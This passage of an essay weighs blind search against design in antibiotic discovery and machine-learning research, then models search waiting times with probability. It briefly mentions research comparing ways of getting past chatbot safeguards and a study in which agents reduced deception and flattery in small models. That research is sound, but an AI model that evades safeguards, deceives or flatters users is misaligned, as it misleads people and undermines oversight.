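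The compounds were the third problem. Companies had built their collections for other diseases, using rules of thumb about which molecules the body absorbs well from a pill. Antibiotics often don't fit these rules. Many are large, complicated natural molecules, and the quick methods chemists used to fill the collections can't produce anything like them, as So and colleagues note. According to *Antibacterial Discovery* (2020), a review of the field, the companies' fatal assumption was that their collections contained any antibiotic-like material.

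People still disagree about how much each of these problems mattered. *Integrating bacterial molecular genetics with chemical biology for renewed antibacterial drug discovery* (2024) suggests that unsuitable compounds may have done more harm than choosing targets first. If so, a company with a better library might have succeeded with the same method. GSK's results cannot settle this, since only three of the 70 screens used whole cells, and those three tested the same kind of compounds.

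Theory chose the protein in GSK's campaign, but robots then tested compounds one after another, and nobody knew which would work. GSK was comparing one kind of search with another, and neither was analytical design, so it is not quite right to say, as is sometimes done, that design lost to trial and error. The campaign does show that extra theory need not make a search more productive. The scientists knew far more about bacteria than Waksman had, but not about the things that turned out to matter, such as how molecules get into a cell.

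### Where design works

Once someone has found a class of antibiotics, chemists can design many improvements to it. In the late 1950s chemists at the British company Beecham isolated the core of the penicillin molecule, which allowed them to attach side chains of their choice. Resistant staphylococci made an enzyme that cut the core open. A bulky side chain that hindered this enzyme gave methicillin, and a different one gave ampicillin, which can enter some Gram-negative bacteria that the original penicillin could not. The fluoroquinolones, among the most widely used antibiotics today, came from a small project to improve nalidixic acid, an unremarkable drug from the early 1960s.

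Chemists still have to make and test each new version, and many fail. But they start from a molecule that already enters the cell and kills it, and they can often see from its structure what needs changing. Pompliano (2007), in *Antibacterial discovery*, contrasts this with work on new targets, where leads are scarce and chemists have no established link between structure and activity to follow. Silver said of the modified drugs, "This is real science and it makes very good drugs", but added that resistance keeps happening.

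So in antibiotics, the breakthroughs came more from search and the refinements more from design, the reverse of Arthur's account of inventions such as radar. Premise 1 therefore holds for the breakthroughs, and the argument depends on this.

### Other drugs

Antibiotics may be unusual among drugs in how they were found. Two groups have tried to tally how companies found *first-in-class* drugs, the first to treat a disease by a particular mechanism, and reached opposite results.

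David Swinney and Jason Anthony, in *How were new medicines discovered?* (2011), studied drugs that US regulators approved between 1999 and 2008. Of the 50 first-in-class small-molecule drugs, 28 came from phenotypic screening, which tests compounds on cells or animals without choosing a target in advance, and 17 came from target-based work. Jörg Eder and colleagues, in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014), extended the period to 2013 and counted 113 first-in-class drugs. They attributed 78 to target-based approaches and only eight to phenotypic screening.

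Part of the difference comes from the extra five years, since drugs take a decade or more to develop and many target-based projects had only just begun to produce them. Eder and colleagues also counted 33 biologics, such as antibodies, among their 78, although target-based work would still have had a majority if they had counted only small molecules. The largest difference is in how the papers define their categories. Eder and colleagues put 25 drugs in a separate category because the search for them had started from a compound with known effects. They used "phenotypic screening" only for tests of large numbers of compounds, while Swinney and Anthony used the term more broadly.

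Taleb has claimed that few drugs came from design. Swinney and Anthony's count seems to support this and Eder's seems to refute it, but neither measures how many drugs were designed. Both put all target-based drugs together, whether a robot found them by testing half a million compounds or a chemist worked out the right molecule on paper. Some cases of design are fairly clear. In the 1970s, David Cushman and Miguel Ondetti at the company Squibb had little luck with random screening for a drug to lower blood pressure, and then designed captopril from a model of how the target enzyme binds other molecules. Taleb is probably right that such cases are a minority, but the counts can't show how small a minority, and they don't support the stronger claim that theory hardly helps.

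### Antibiotics and machine learning

Since about 2020, researchers have used machine learning to choose which compounds to test and, more recently, to invent new ones. The best-known early result is halicin, from the MIT project that trained a model on 2,335 molecules. Jonathan Stokes and colleagues first applied the model to a library of about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates (*A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, 2020). In lab tests, 51 of the 99 molecules it ranked highest stopped *E. coli* from growing, compared with two of the 63 it ranked lowest. Halicin, which other scientists had studied for diabetes, ranked near the top.

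Later projects design molecules that do not yet exist. Nature's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance* (2026) describes one from James Collins's laboratory at MIT. Its models produced several million structures predicted to work against gonorrhoea or *Staphylococcus aureus*. Filters for toxicity, potency and ease of manufacture cut these to fewer than 5,000, of which 90 looked feasible. Most of the 90 proved impossible to make, but a firm produced 22, and six of those killed or inhibited bacteria. César de la Fuente's group at the University of Pennsylvania had a higher success rate with peptides, which are short chains of amino acids and much easier to make to order. The group has made about 100 designs, and about 86% were active against at least one pathogen.

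| Compounds tested | Number | Active | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training molecules for the halicin model | 2,335 | 120 | 5% |
| The model's top choices among existing drugs and candidates | 99 | 51 | 52% |
| Its choices from 107 million other molecules | 23 | 8 | 35% |
| Small molecules designed in Collins's laboratory | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| Peptides designed in de la Fuente's laboratory | about 100 | about 86 | 86% |

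The rows are not strictly comparable. De la Fuente's model starts from a template peptide, and people remove unpromising designs before anyone makes them, so the task is closer to improving a known class. The halicin model's training molecules included many known medicines, so 5% is higher than a company would get from an ordinary library. Still, the gap between the halicin model's top-ranked and bottom-ranked molecules is too large to be luck. The model could partly predict which molecules would work, which makes the search less blind in Simonton's terms.

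AI had no part in finding enterololin, a compound that attacks certain gut bacteria and spares most others, although people often list it among AI's discoveries. Stokes's laboratory, now at McMaster University in Canada, found it by physically testing about 10,000 compounds and filtering the results until one remained. The researchers then used an AI program called DiffDock to predict which bacterial protein it binds to, and confirmed the prediction in the laboratory. Using AI saved them time in working out how the drug acts.

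So AI makes the search faster and less blind, but it mostly improves prediction at the first step, finding compounds that kill bacteria in a dish, which was never the hardest part. In an opinion piece for GARDP (2026), a partnership that supports antibiotic development, Akhila Kosaraju puts the chance that an early compound becomes an approved drug at one or two in 10,000, compared with about one in ten for a compound that enters human trials. Kosaraju has an interest in the field because she runs a venture that develops antibiotics with AI, but the figures come from earlier work and are discouraging for it. They imply that nearly all the compounds that fail do so before human trials, because they are toxic, don't reach the infection or have other faults that tests in a dish don't reveal.

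Models could learn to predict these too if they had enough examples, but the most useful examples are scarce. Molly Bartlett of Imperial College London told Nature that some databases hold more than 100,000 molecules, but that often only 3% of those can get into the bacteria she studies. She wants that share to be at least 10% in her training data. Many of GSK's hits failed because they could not get into the cell, so better data on this problem might help the field more than a better way of generating molecules.

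*Harnessing AI to Revolutionize Antibiotic Discovery* (American Society for Microbiology, 2025) describes how Stokes's group restricts its designs to combinations of building blocks that chemists know how to join. That still leaves 46 billion possible molecules, and nobody can say which, if any, will become a drug.

No antibiotic molecule found or designed by AI had been approved for patients by the time of Nature's article, and the article places the whole field in the preclinical stage. AI-designed phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, have gone further. In October 2026 the start-up Radical Numerics (2026) announced that doctors had given a patient phages designed by its AI model Omnii-1. The patient had an *E. coli* infection, and the bacteria had resisted both antibiotics and the phages already available (Bender, *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection*,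 2026). The designed phages killed the patient's bacteria in the laboratory, but the company has not disclosed how the patient responded (EconoTimes, *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient*, 2026).

### Two new classes in 2025

Meanwhile, older methods produced two new classes of antibiotic. The US Food and Drug Administration approved gepotidacin for urinary infections in March 2025 and for gonorrhoea on 11 December, and approved zoliflodacin, also for gonorrhoea, the next day (Osheroff, 2026, *Gyrase and Topoisomerase IV as Antibacterial Targets for Gepotidacin and Zoliflodacin*). Both drugs attack gyrase and topoisomerase IV, two enzymes that bacteria need to manage their DNA. Fluoroquinolones attack the same enzymes, but the new drugs bind to them differently and so still work on many resistant strains.

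These could count as breakthroughs because they have new chemical cores that others can build on. By Arthur's standard, though, they are closer to refinements, because they serve the same purpose by disabling the same enzymes.

Zoliflodacin, at least, came from a search. Researchers found its ancestor, QPT-1, by screening a library of compounds for any that killed whole bacteria, as Alita Miller and colleagues reported in 2008. They identified its target only afterwards, by sequencing the genes of bacteria that had become resistant to it. Waksman's method was similar, but he searched soil instead of a chemical library.

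Theory was roughly right about which targets to pursue. In most species studied, gepotidacin inhibits both of its target enzymes about equally, so a bacterium needs mutations in both to become resistant. Silver had listed this pair among the promising multiple targets in her 2013 workshop talk. That was a weak forecast, because companies were already developing both drugs by then and she gave no date.

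### The dates

Waksman's method and others copied from it produced six classes of antibiotics in 15 years, and the quinolones followed in the early 1960s. After that, new classes became rare. Among the classes that had reached patients by 2013, Silver dates the most recent discovery to 1987, and calls the decades that followed a "discovery void".

Approval dates don't show when antibiotics were discovered. Regulators approved retapamulin, a skin treatment, in 2007, but chemists had discovered its class in 1950. Daptomycin dates from the 1980s but reached the market in 2003. Approvals alone would therefore suggest that companies were still finding new kinds of antibiotic in the 2000s, long after they had largely stopped.

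The gap also reflects a drop in effort. A course of antibiotics lasts days, while a patient may take a blood-pressure drug for life. According to an estimate cited by So and colleagues, an antibiotic approved in the early 1990s would earn about $2.4 billion over its lifetime, compared with $4.2 billion for a nervous-system drug. As companies closed their programmes, they also lost experienced staff, which *The future of antibiotics* (2014) lists among the reasons that discovery became harder. The drought would look shorter if measured in attempts rather than years, although GSK's results show that the odds per attempt had also become very poor.

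Hardly anyone seems to have foreseen either the cluster of discoveries or the gap that followed. In 1938 there was no reason to expect half a dozen new classes of antibiotics within twenty years. By the late 1940s, the rate of discovery made it reasonable to expect more, and companies were buying soil samples from around the world to look for them. That forecast was right for a while, but the rate gave no indication of when the supply would run out. A company could have had some warning by tracking how many of its finds were repeats, since a rising share of repeats means that nearly all the common compounds have been found.

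Macfarlane Burnet and David White shared the confidence of the time, predicting in a 1972 textbook that the future of infectious disease would most likely be very dull, although they allowed for the sudden arrival of a dangerous new infection. In 1995 genomes made the industry hopeful again, and GSK then spent seven years screening. Pessimistic claims have not been much more reliable. In August 2025 the American Society for Microbiology wrote that nobody had discovered a new class of antibiotics in 40 years. But gepotidacin had been approved that March, and the compound that led to zoliflodacin had been described in print 17 years earlier.

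## How machine-learning methods were found

Trial and error can happen at two levels in machine learning. Researchers choose a method, meaning the layout of a neural network, the data and the training procedure, and a computer then trains the network. Premise 1 concerns only the researchers' part, but people often confuse the two. In *Completely OT*, Goldstein (2018) copied the opening of a 2018 Science report to a mailing list. That opening describes machine-learning algorithms as ones "in which computers learn through trial and error", and in the same sentence reports a charge that they have become "alchemy", which was a criticism of how researchers find their methods.

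### Training a network and inventing a method

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called *weights*. Large networks have billions of them, and training usually starts from random values. The computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error and works out the *gradient*, which is how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

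Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, and its error is (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 5 the gradient is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. The gradient is positive, which means the error rises with *w*, so the computer lowers *w* without trying any other value.

Laboratories that improve enzymes by directed evolution have no equivalent of the gradient. It would be like a list of the effects of all 5,700 single changes to an enzyme, for about as much work as a few tests. So ordinary training is not blind. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and the training favours those that scored well, is closer to trial and error, but it also uses a gradient to adjust the weights.

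Researchers who invent methods have no gradient to follow. They usually can't calculate how swapping one part of a network for another will affect the finished system. They have to train it both ways and compare the results, and each trained network is one attempt.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, and Ben Recht won an award for an old paper at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said, "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). The audience applauded for 40 seconds. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, explains "alchemy" as a complaint about tricks that work well but that nobody understands. It compares them with cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical basis.

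Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, thought the charge was insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he replied that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before they had thermodynamics. He also thought insisting on theory had done damage. Researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training would converge, although the networks worked. LeCun compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

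LeCun's example of the computer preceding computer science is weak, because Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. But other examples of technology preceding its theory are easy to find. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* points out that people improved the shapes of ships for thousands of years before scientists in the nineteenth century developed equations for the flow of water.

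The two sides disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggests, and both accepted something close to premise 1. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) said they wanted more controlled experiments to explain why methods work and less "trying things until they work", but no less invention. They also described a kind of selection in which practitioners adjust a network's design until the usual training procedure can train it. The surviving designs suit that procedure, so a procedure that is better in theory may do worse with them. LeCun did not claim that researchers had derived their methods from theory either.

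Nine years later, the theory has still not caught up. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that measured performance still guides the field, while scientific understanding often lags. One reason it gives is that AI developers can optimise directly for the scores they use to judge progress, which practical and ethical limits rule out in medicine. When people can test an idea easily, they have less need for a theory to predict the result.

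### Gated layers

One well-known result without an explanation concerns the *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer alternates attention layers, which pass information between words, with feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one set of weights, applies a simple *activation function* and multiplies the result by a second set. The usual function at the time was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

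Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested *gated* layers. These multiply the input by two separate sets of weights, apply the activation function to one of the results, and then multiply the two results together, number by number:

- Ordinary layer: *f*(*xW*) *W*₂
- Gated layer: (*f*(*xW*) ⊗ *xV*) *W*₂

Here *x* is the input, *f* is the activation function, *W*, *V* and *W*₂ are sets of weights, and ⊗ is element-by-element multiplication. Gated layers have an extra set of weights, so Shazeer made them a third narrower to keep size and computation the same across networks. The table gives each network's error in predicting missing text, on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better.

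| Activation function | Ordinary layer | Gated layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 1.648 |
| Sigmoid | not tested | 1.663 |
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |

Every gated layer beat every ordinary one, but the ranking within each group would have been hard to guess. Swish was the worst function in an ordinary layer and the second best in a gated one, so someone who had tested only ordinary layers would have had good reason to drop it. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". Gated layers with Swish, known as SwiGLU, have since become standard in open language models.

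Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offered an explanation based on a simplified two-layer network. Such a network learns some patterns in its data much faster than others, and the slowest ones hold up training. The ratio of the fastest rate to the slowest is the *condition number*. For *n* training examples of *d* numbers each, it grows roughly as *n*/*d* in an ordinary network but only as *n*/*d*² in a gated one. Gating therefore evens out the rates and speeds up training. Lyu and colleagues also found that gating does little to narrow the gap between a network's performance on its training data and on new data.

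This proof improves our understanding, but it came after the choice it explains and covers a much simpler network than a transformer. A researcher who had it in 2020 would still have needed to train a transformer to find out how much gating helped.

Shazeer's search was also very short. He tried five gated layers, all close variants of one that other researchers had published in 2016. Nobody could predict which would work best, but the candidates were good enough that this hardly mattered.

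### Most changes to the transformer don't help

Shazeer's gated layers were unusually successful. By 2021 researchers had published many modifications to the transformer, usually with evidence of improvement, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues tested more than 40 of these modifications under the same conditions, on a model with 223 million weights, in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Most made no meaningful difference or made the model worse.

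The changes that did help tended to be small, such as gated layers, or to make the model larger or slower. Others came from people who had worked in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used for the tests. Performance may therefore depend on details of the code that papers rarely report. That would make progress even harder to predict, because a change that worked for its inventors might not work elsewhere.

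Narang and colleagues checked whether they had tested the failed changes fairly. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the versions used in the tests, and the six who replied confirmed that the versions were correct. They also tried to improve one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, by adjusting its settings. Only two of 25 configurations did better than the first attempt, and the best still performed worse than the ordinary transformer.

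Little has changed since. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 newer modifications (20 counting the unmodified baseline) on a model with 1.2 billion weights. Six seemed to help, but with so many comparisons some will look good by luck, and only two passed a stricter test that allows for this. One of those two then failed in a model with 3 billion weights, where training broke down in all three runs.

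Even so, the strict count may be too harsh. At the larger size, seven promising modifications completed training, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. All were compared with the same single baseline run, so an unusually poor run would have inflated every gain, but the gains are several times the usual variation between runs. The ranking changed a lot between the two sizes. The modification that ranked first among all those tested at 1.2 billion weights came sixth at 3 billion, and the one that ranked seventh came first.

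Zhao and colleagues estimate that about five of Narang's 40-odd modifications gave a meaningful improvement, or roughly one in eight. GlaxoSmithKline got leads from five of its 70 antibiotic screens, or one in 14. These are different kinds of success, but in both fields most attempts by well-informed people failed. One test of a model with 1.2 billion weights took about 16 hours on eight processors, so a team with a single such machine could try all 19 modifications in about two weeks, whereas GlaxoSmithKline needed seven years for its screens.

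### Methods that came from theory

Some important methods came from theory. *Diffusion models*, which many image generators use, began with an idea from physics. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues considered the effect of repeatedly adding a little random noise to a picture until only noise remains. The mathematics shows that if each step is small enough, its reverse has a simple form, which a network can learn. Once a network has learned all the reverse steps, it can turn pure noise into a new picture. By Arthur's test, diffusion models were a breakthrough because they rest on a different principle from earlier image generators.

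The first pictures based on the theory were unimpressive, and five years passed before Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel produced excellent ones in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Part of their improvement came from departing from the theory. The derivation gave more weight to errors at some noise levels than at others, and they found that the pictures got better when they dropped this weighting.

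A purer case of design is a rule for carrying training settings from small models to large ones. The most important setting is the *learning rate*, which controls how far each weight moves at every step of training. If it is too low, training is slow, and if it is too high, training can break down. The best value changes with the size of the network, and nobody can afford to train the largest models dozens of times to find it. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out how it should change. For the middle layers of a network, and for the commonly used training procedure Adam, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

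1. Each unit in a layer of width *n* adds up *n* products of a weight and an input. Before training the weights are random, so positive and negative products largely cancel, and the sum grows only as √*n*. Making the initial weights smaller by a factor of √*n* keeps the sum at the same size in any network.
2. Training moves the weights in a coordinated way, because the gradient pushes each of them in whichever direction moves the sum as required. The *n* changes therefore add up instead of cancelling. If each weight moves by about the learning rate η, the sum changes by about η × *n*.
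3. For a step of training to have the same effect in a wide network as in a narrow one, η × *n* must stay the same. The learning rate should therefore fall in proportion to 1/*n*.

Suppose the best learning rate at a width of 256 is 0.008. A network of width 4,096 is 16 times as wide, so the rule gives 0.008 / 16 = 0.0005. If the researchers kept 0.008, each step would change the sums 16 times as much as in the small network.

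In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang and colleagues tested this and the companion rules for other layers. They tuned the settings on a model with 40 million weights and used them to train a model with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published results for a version of GPT-3 of the same size, and the tuning used 7% as much computation as the main training run. This is analytical design in the strict sense, because the theory predicted a good setting for the large model before anyone had trained it. But the rule gives only the ratio between the two models' learning rates, so somebody still has to find the best rate for the small model by trying several.

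### How well researchers can predict results

So far the evidence about foresight has been indirect. A low success rate doesn't prove that researchers are guessing, because they might know in advance that an idea will probably fail. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested foresight directly in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They showed people pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, without the results, and asked which idea had done better on most of the paper's tests.

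The researchers recruited 25 experts in language processing, in groups of five, to judge 45 pairs on topics they knew. They also built an AI system by further training the language model GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and letting it look up older papers.

| Who predicted | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, by majority vote of five | 45 | 48.9% |
| The best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
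| The specially trained system | 45 | 64.4% |
| The specially trained system | 1,585 | 77.0% |

The experts did no better than chance, and they hardly agreed with one another. Their individual answers matched the majority of their group 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would match theirs about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

With only 45 pairs, however, luck could move a score by about 15 percentage points either way, so the experts' true accuracy might be over 60%. The pairs were also harder than average, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each, much less time than people spend thinking about projects they choose themselves. Because the pairs came from published papers, they probably included few hopeless ideas, which would have been easier to spot.

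The system's result on the full set is firmer, and it bears on premise 1 differently. If a model can learn to pick the winner 77% of the time, the outcomes are partly predictable, even if people can't predict them. The model was still 63.6% accurate on 35 unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen. It did not seem to be using anything like a theory. Training GPT-4.1 on the results alone raised its accuracy from about 51% to 77%, but training it to write out its reasoning first left it at about 48%.

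Other leading models of the time scored near 50% without the special training. These scores may slightly understate their ability, because Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and marked an answer wrong if it changed with the order. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models with similar training can match or beat the leading general models at such predictions. The paper doesn't show how much effort the predictions would save a research team.

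Judging AI safety research proposals seems to be even harder for models. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between the two proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), and two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

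The 77% for humans measures agreement with other experts. Nobody carried out all the proposals to see which ones worked. Experts may agree on what good research looks like and still be poor at predicting results, so *TASTE* is weaker evidence about premise 1 than the study of published ideas.

### A few large ideas or many small ones

Most of the modifications in these tests were refinements, but the argument needs premise 1 to hold for breakthroughs. How much this matters depends on how much of the field's progress came from each. Progress is often measured by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation required had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence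 interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The total gain was about 22,000-fold, but the estimate could not show which ideas produced it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular innovations to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Most of the innovations they tested saved less than half the computation, and together they gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

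They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the amount of computation that a typical notable model used in 2023, and arrived at this breakdown:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
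| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| The other innovations they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The gains multiply, so the shares use logarithms. On these figures, two changes account for 88% of the progress.

The figure for transformers should be treated with caution. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho notes that the study extrapolates its trends to models with more than a million times the computation of any LSTM in the experiments. He also thinks much of the progress may have come from better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs, so design alone seems unlikely to have made the newer one vastly more efficient. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han compared old and new designs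 using old and new data. Their results, taken at face value, also suggest that data mattered most between 2019 and 2024.

Small improvements add up when many people work on a fixed problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as they can. Gundlach found in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that efficiency at this scale rose by a factor of about 1.6 a year. In the medium-sized version of the contest, the vast majority of records beat the previous one by a modest factor. The cost of these improvements is fairly regular. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

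At the frontier, both kinds of idea may have mattered less than buying more processors, which involves little blind search. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the computation behind the leading models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry made that computation only 7.5 times as effective.

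If the transformer really accounts for most of the gain in efficiency, how people found it matters a great deal. They used both reasoning and trial. Its inventors dropped the word-by-word reading of earlier designs so that a computer could process all the words at once. They also used an argument about random sums, much like the first step in the learning-rate rule, to keep certain numbers from growing too large. But a note in their paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), credits one of them, Niki Parmar, with testing "countless model variants".

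The second change, the better balance between model size and data, came from a different kind of search. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of data, and in 2022 published the pattern they found. Like Durand and Lesley with their 48 propellers, they did not know what the tests would show, but they could plan how many to run.

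The transformer's advantage grew with scale, which also makes breakthroughs harder to foresee. According to Epoch AI, it needed about six times less computation than an LSTM in the smallest experiments and 26 times less in somewhat larger ones. Another idea could lose to the existing method in a small test and still win at full size. Researchers who screen ideas on small models, as nearly all must, would discard it.

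### Automated search

Some researchers have automated the search for methods. One early attempt, in 2019, started with the ordinary transformer and evolved variants of it over many generations. When Narang and colleagues tested the winning variant, the Evolved Transformer, it was slightly worse than the original at predicting text and much worse at summarising it.

*AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Alexander Novikov and colleagues, describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that also breeds variants, but uses a language model to propose them. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that scores any version. AlphaEvolve shows the language model some of the better programs found so far, and the model suggests a change. The system then runs the changed program and scores it. It stores good programs in a database, along with some kept only because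 they are different, and later rounds build on them, so the process is almost literally variation, selection and retention.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method had needed 49 since 1969. It also sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, which cut their total training time by 1%.

Novikov and colleagues switched off parts of the system to see which ones mattered. It did worse when every suggestion had to start from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, and when it used only a smaller, weaker language model. So selection mattered, as Campbell would have expected, and so did the quality of the suggestions, as Gabora would have. However, the system can only work on problems where a computer can score the results automatically, such as making a program faster.

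AI agents have since done well at safety research, though again on problems that people had already defined well enough to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had agents at the AI company Anthropic work on ten faults in small open models, including deception and a tendency to flatter the user. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

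This kind of automation increases the number of attempts per year without necessarily making each one better informed. It is also better suited to finding refinements than breakthroughs, because a method based on a new principle often performs worse at first than a mature rival, as diffusion models did, and a program that keeps the highest-scoring methods may discard it.

### Breakthroughs and foresight

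Premise 1 holds about as well for refinements in machine learning as it did for soil bacteria. Researchers choose sensible candidates, but most fail, and even the leading experts have trouble predicting which will work.

Machine learning's breakthroughs owe more to theory than those in antibiotics did. Waksman had no way to derive streptomycin, but Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues derived diffusion models, and the inventors of the transformer had reasons for its main features. These cases are closer to Arthur's account of radar. There are only a few of them, though, and people remember successful reasoning better than equally good reasoning that failed.

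But premise 1 is about whether people could foresee success, and an idea can come from theory without anyone knowing how well it will work. In 2015 nobody could have calculated that diffusion models would make better pictures than competing methods. The transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, and others had to build today's language models to discover its advantage at that scale.

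## How long a blind search takes to succeed

Premise 2 is that people usually won't have a good idea of when a blind search will succeed, because the time it takes varies widely. People could have a good idea of the timing without knowing which attempt will succeed. Fairly simple probability shows when the premise is true.

### One rare find

Suppose a laboratory tests 500 compounds a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the drug the chemists want. On average, they will need to test 10,000 compounds, which takes 20 years. Their *waiting time* is the number of years until they succeed. The *hazard rate*, written λ, is the chance of success per year, given that they have not yet succeeded. Here λ = 500/10,000 = 0.05, and it stays constant as long as the chemists keep the same pace and learn nothing from their failures.

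To go *t* years without success, the chemists have to fail 500*t* times in a row. The probability of this is very nearly

P(no success by year *t*) = e^(−λ*t*)

where e is about 2.718. Statisticians call waiting times that follow this formula *exponential*. Their mean is 1/λ, and their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is also 1/λ. So an average wait of 20 years comes with a standard deviation of 20 years. One laboratory in ten would succeed within about 2 years, half would succeed within 14, and one in ten would still be looking after 46.

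The chance of failing for another *s* years is e^(−λ*s*), however long the chemists have already been failing. If λ really is 0.05, then after 30 years without a drug they still have 20 years to wait on average, and the 30 years of failure are no reason to think that success is due or that the search is hopeless.

The spread is narrower if the chemists know that an answer exists, as James Watson did with the four ways of pairing the bases of DNA. Suppose exactly one of 20,000 bottles on a shelf contains the drug, and nobody tests a bottle twice. The average wait is still 20 years, but the search can't last more than 40, and the middle 80% of waits run from 4 to 36 years. Each failure now shortens the expected remaining wait, although it doesn't help the chemists choose which bottle to open next.

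### Ten ordinary steps

If the goal instead requires ten successive discoveries, each with an exponential wait averaging two years, the total still averages 20 years. But the middle 80% of outcomes runs only from about 12 to 28 years, because a project with some slow steps will probably have some quick ones too.

Each step has a standard deviation of two years, so its variance (the standard deviation squared) is 4. The variances of independent steps add up, so ten steps have a variance of 40 and a standard deviation of √40, or 6.3 years. With *n* equal steps, the standard deviation of the total time is its mean divided by √*n*. One rare find is therefore harder to time than a chain of ordinary finds that takes equally long on average, even though each find in the chain depends just as much on luck.

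Forecasters can also track progress through a chain. If they can see that seven of the ten steps are finished, they should expect about six more years. The chemists looking for one rare compound get no such sign of progress.

This advantage depends on the steps being of similar length. If one step averages 15.5 years and the other nine average six months each, the standard deviation is 15.6 years, not much smaller than for a single find. The luck at each step must also be independent of the luck at the others. If a shortage of money slows every step, the delays add up instead of cancelling out.

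Forecasters also need to know roughly how many steps there are. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, compared one-step models with models that have several steps of unknown difficulty. With several steps, the chance of success in a given year starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades the two models agreed to within a factor of two. By then, a forecaster who could not see the steps had to allow that only one might be left.

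### When nobody knows the rate

Real searchers seldom know their odds, as the chemists in the example did when they knew that one compound in 10,000 would work. Suppose instead that the chemists think λ is either 0.2 (an average wait of 5 years) or 0.02 (an average of 50), and at first consider these equally likely. The chance of going ten years without success is 14% at the faster rate and 82% at the slower one. So after ten years of failure, they should consider the slower rate about six times as likely as the faster one, and their expected further wait has risen from 27.5 years to about 44.

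The search itself is no harder than it was. As the philosopher Toby Ord puts it, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed". Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works out what happens when the rate could be anything from zero up to some maximum *K*, with every value equally likely at the start. Averaging e^(−λ*t*) over all these rates gives

P(no success by year *t*) = (1 − e^(−*Kt*)) / *Kt*

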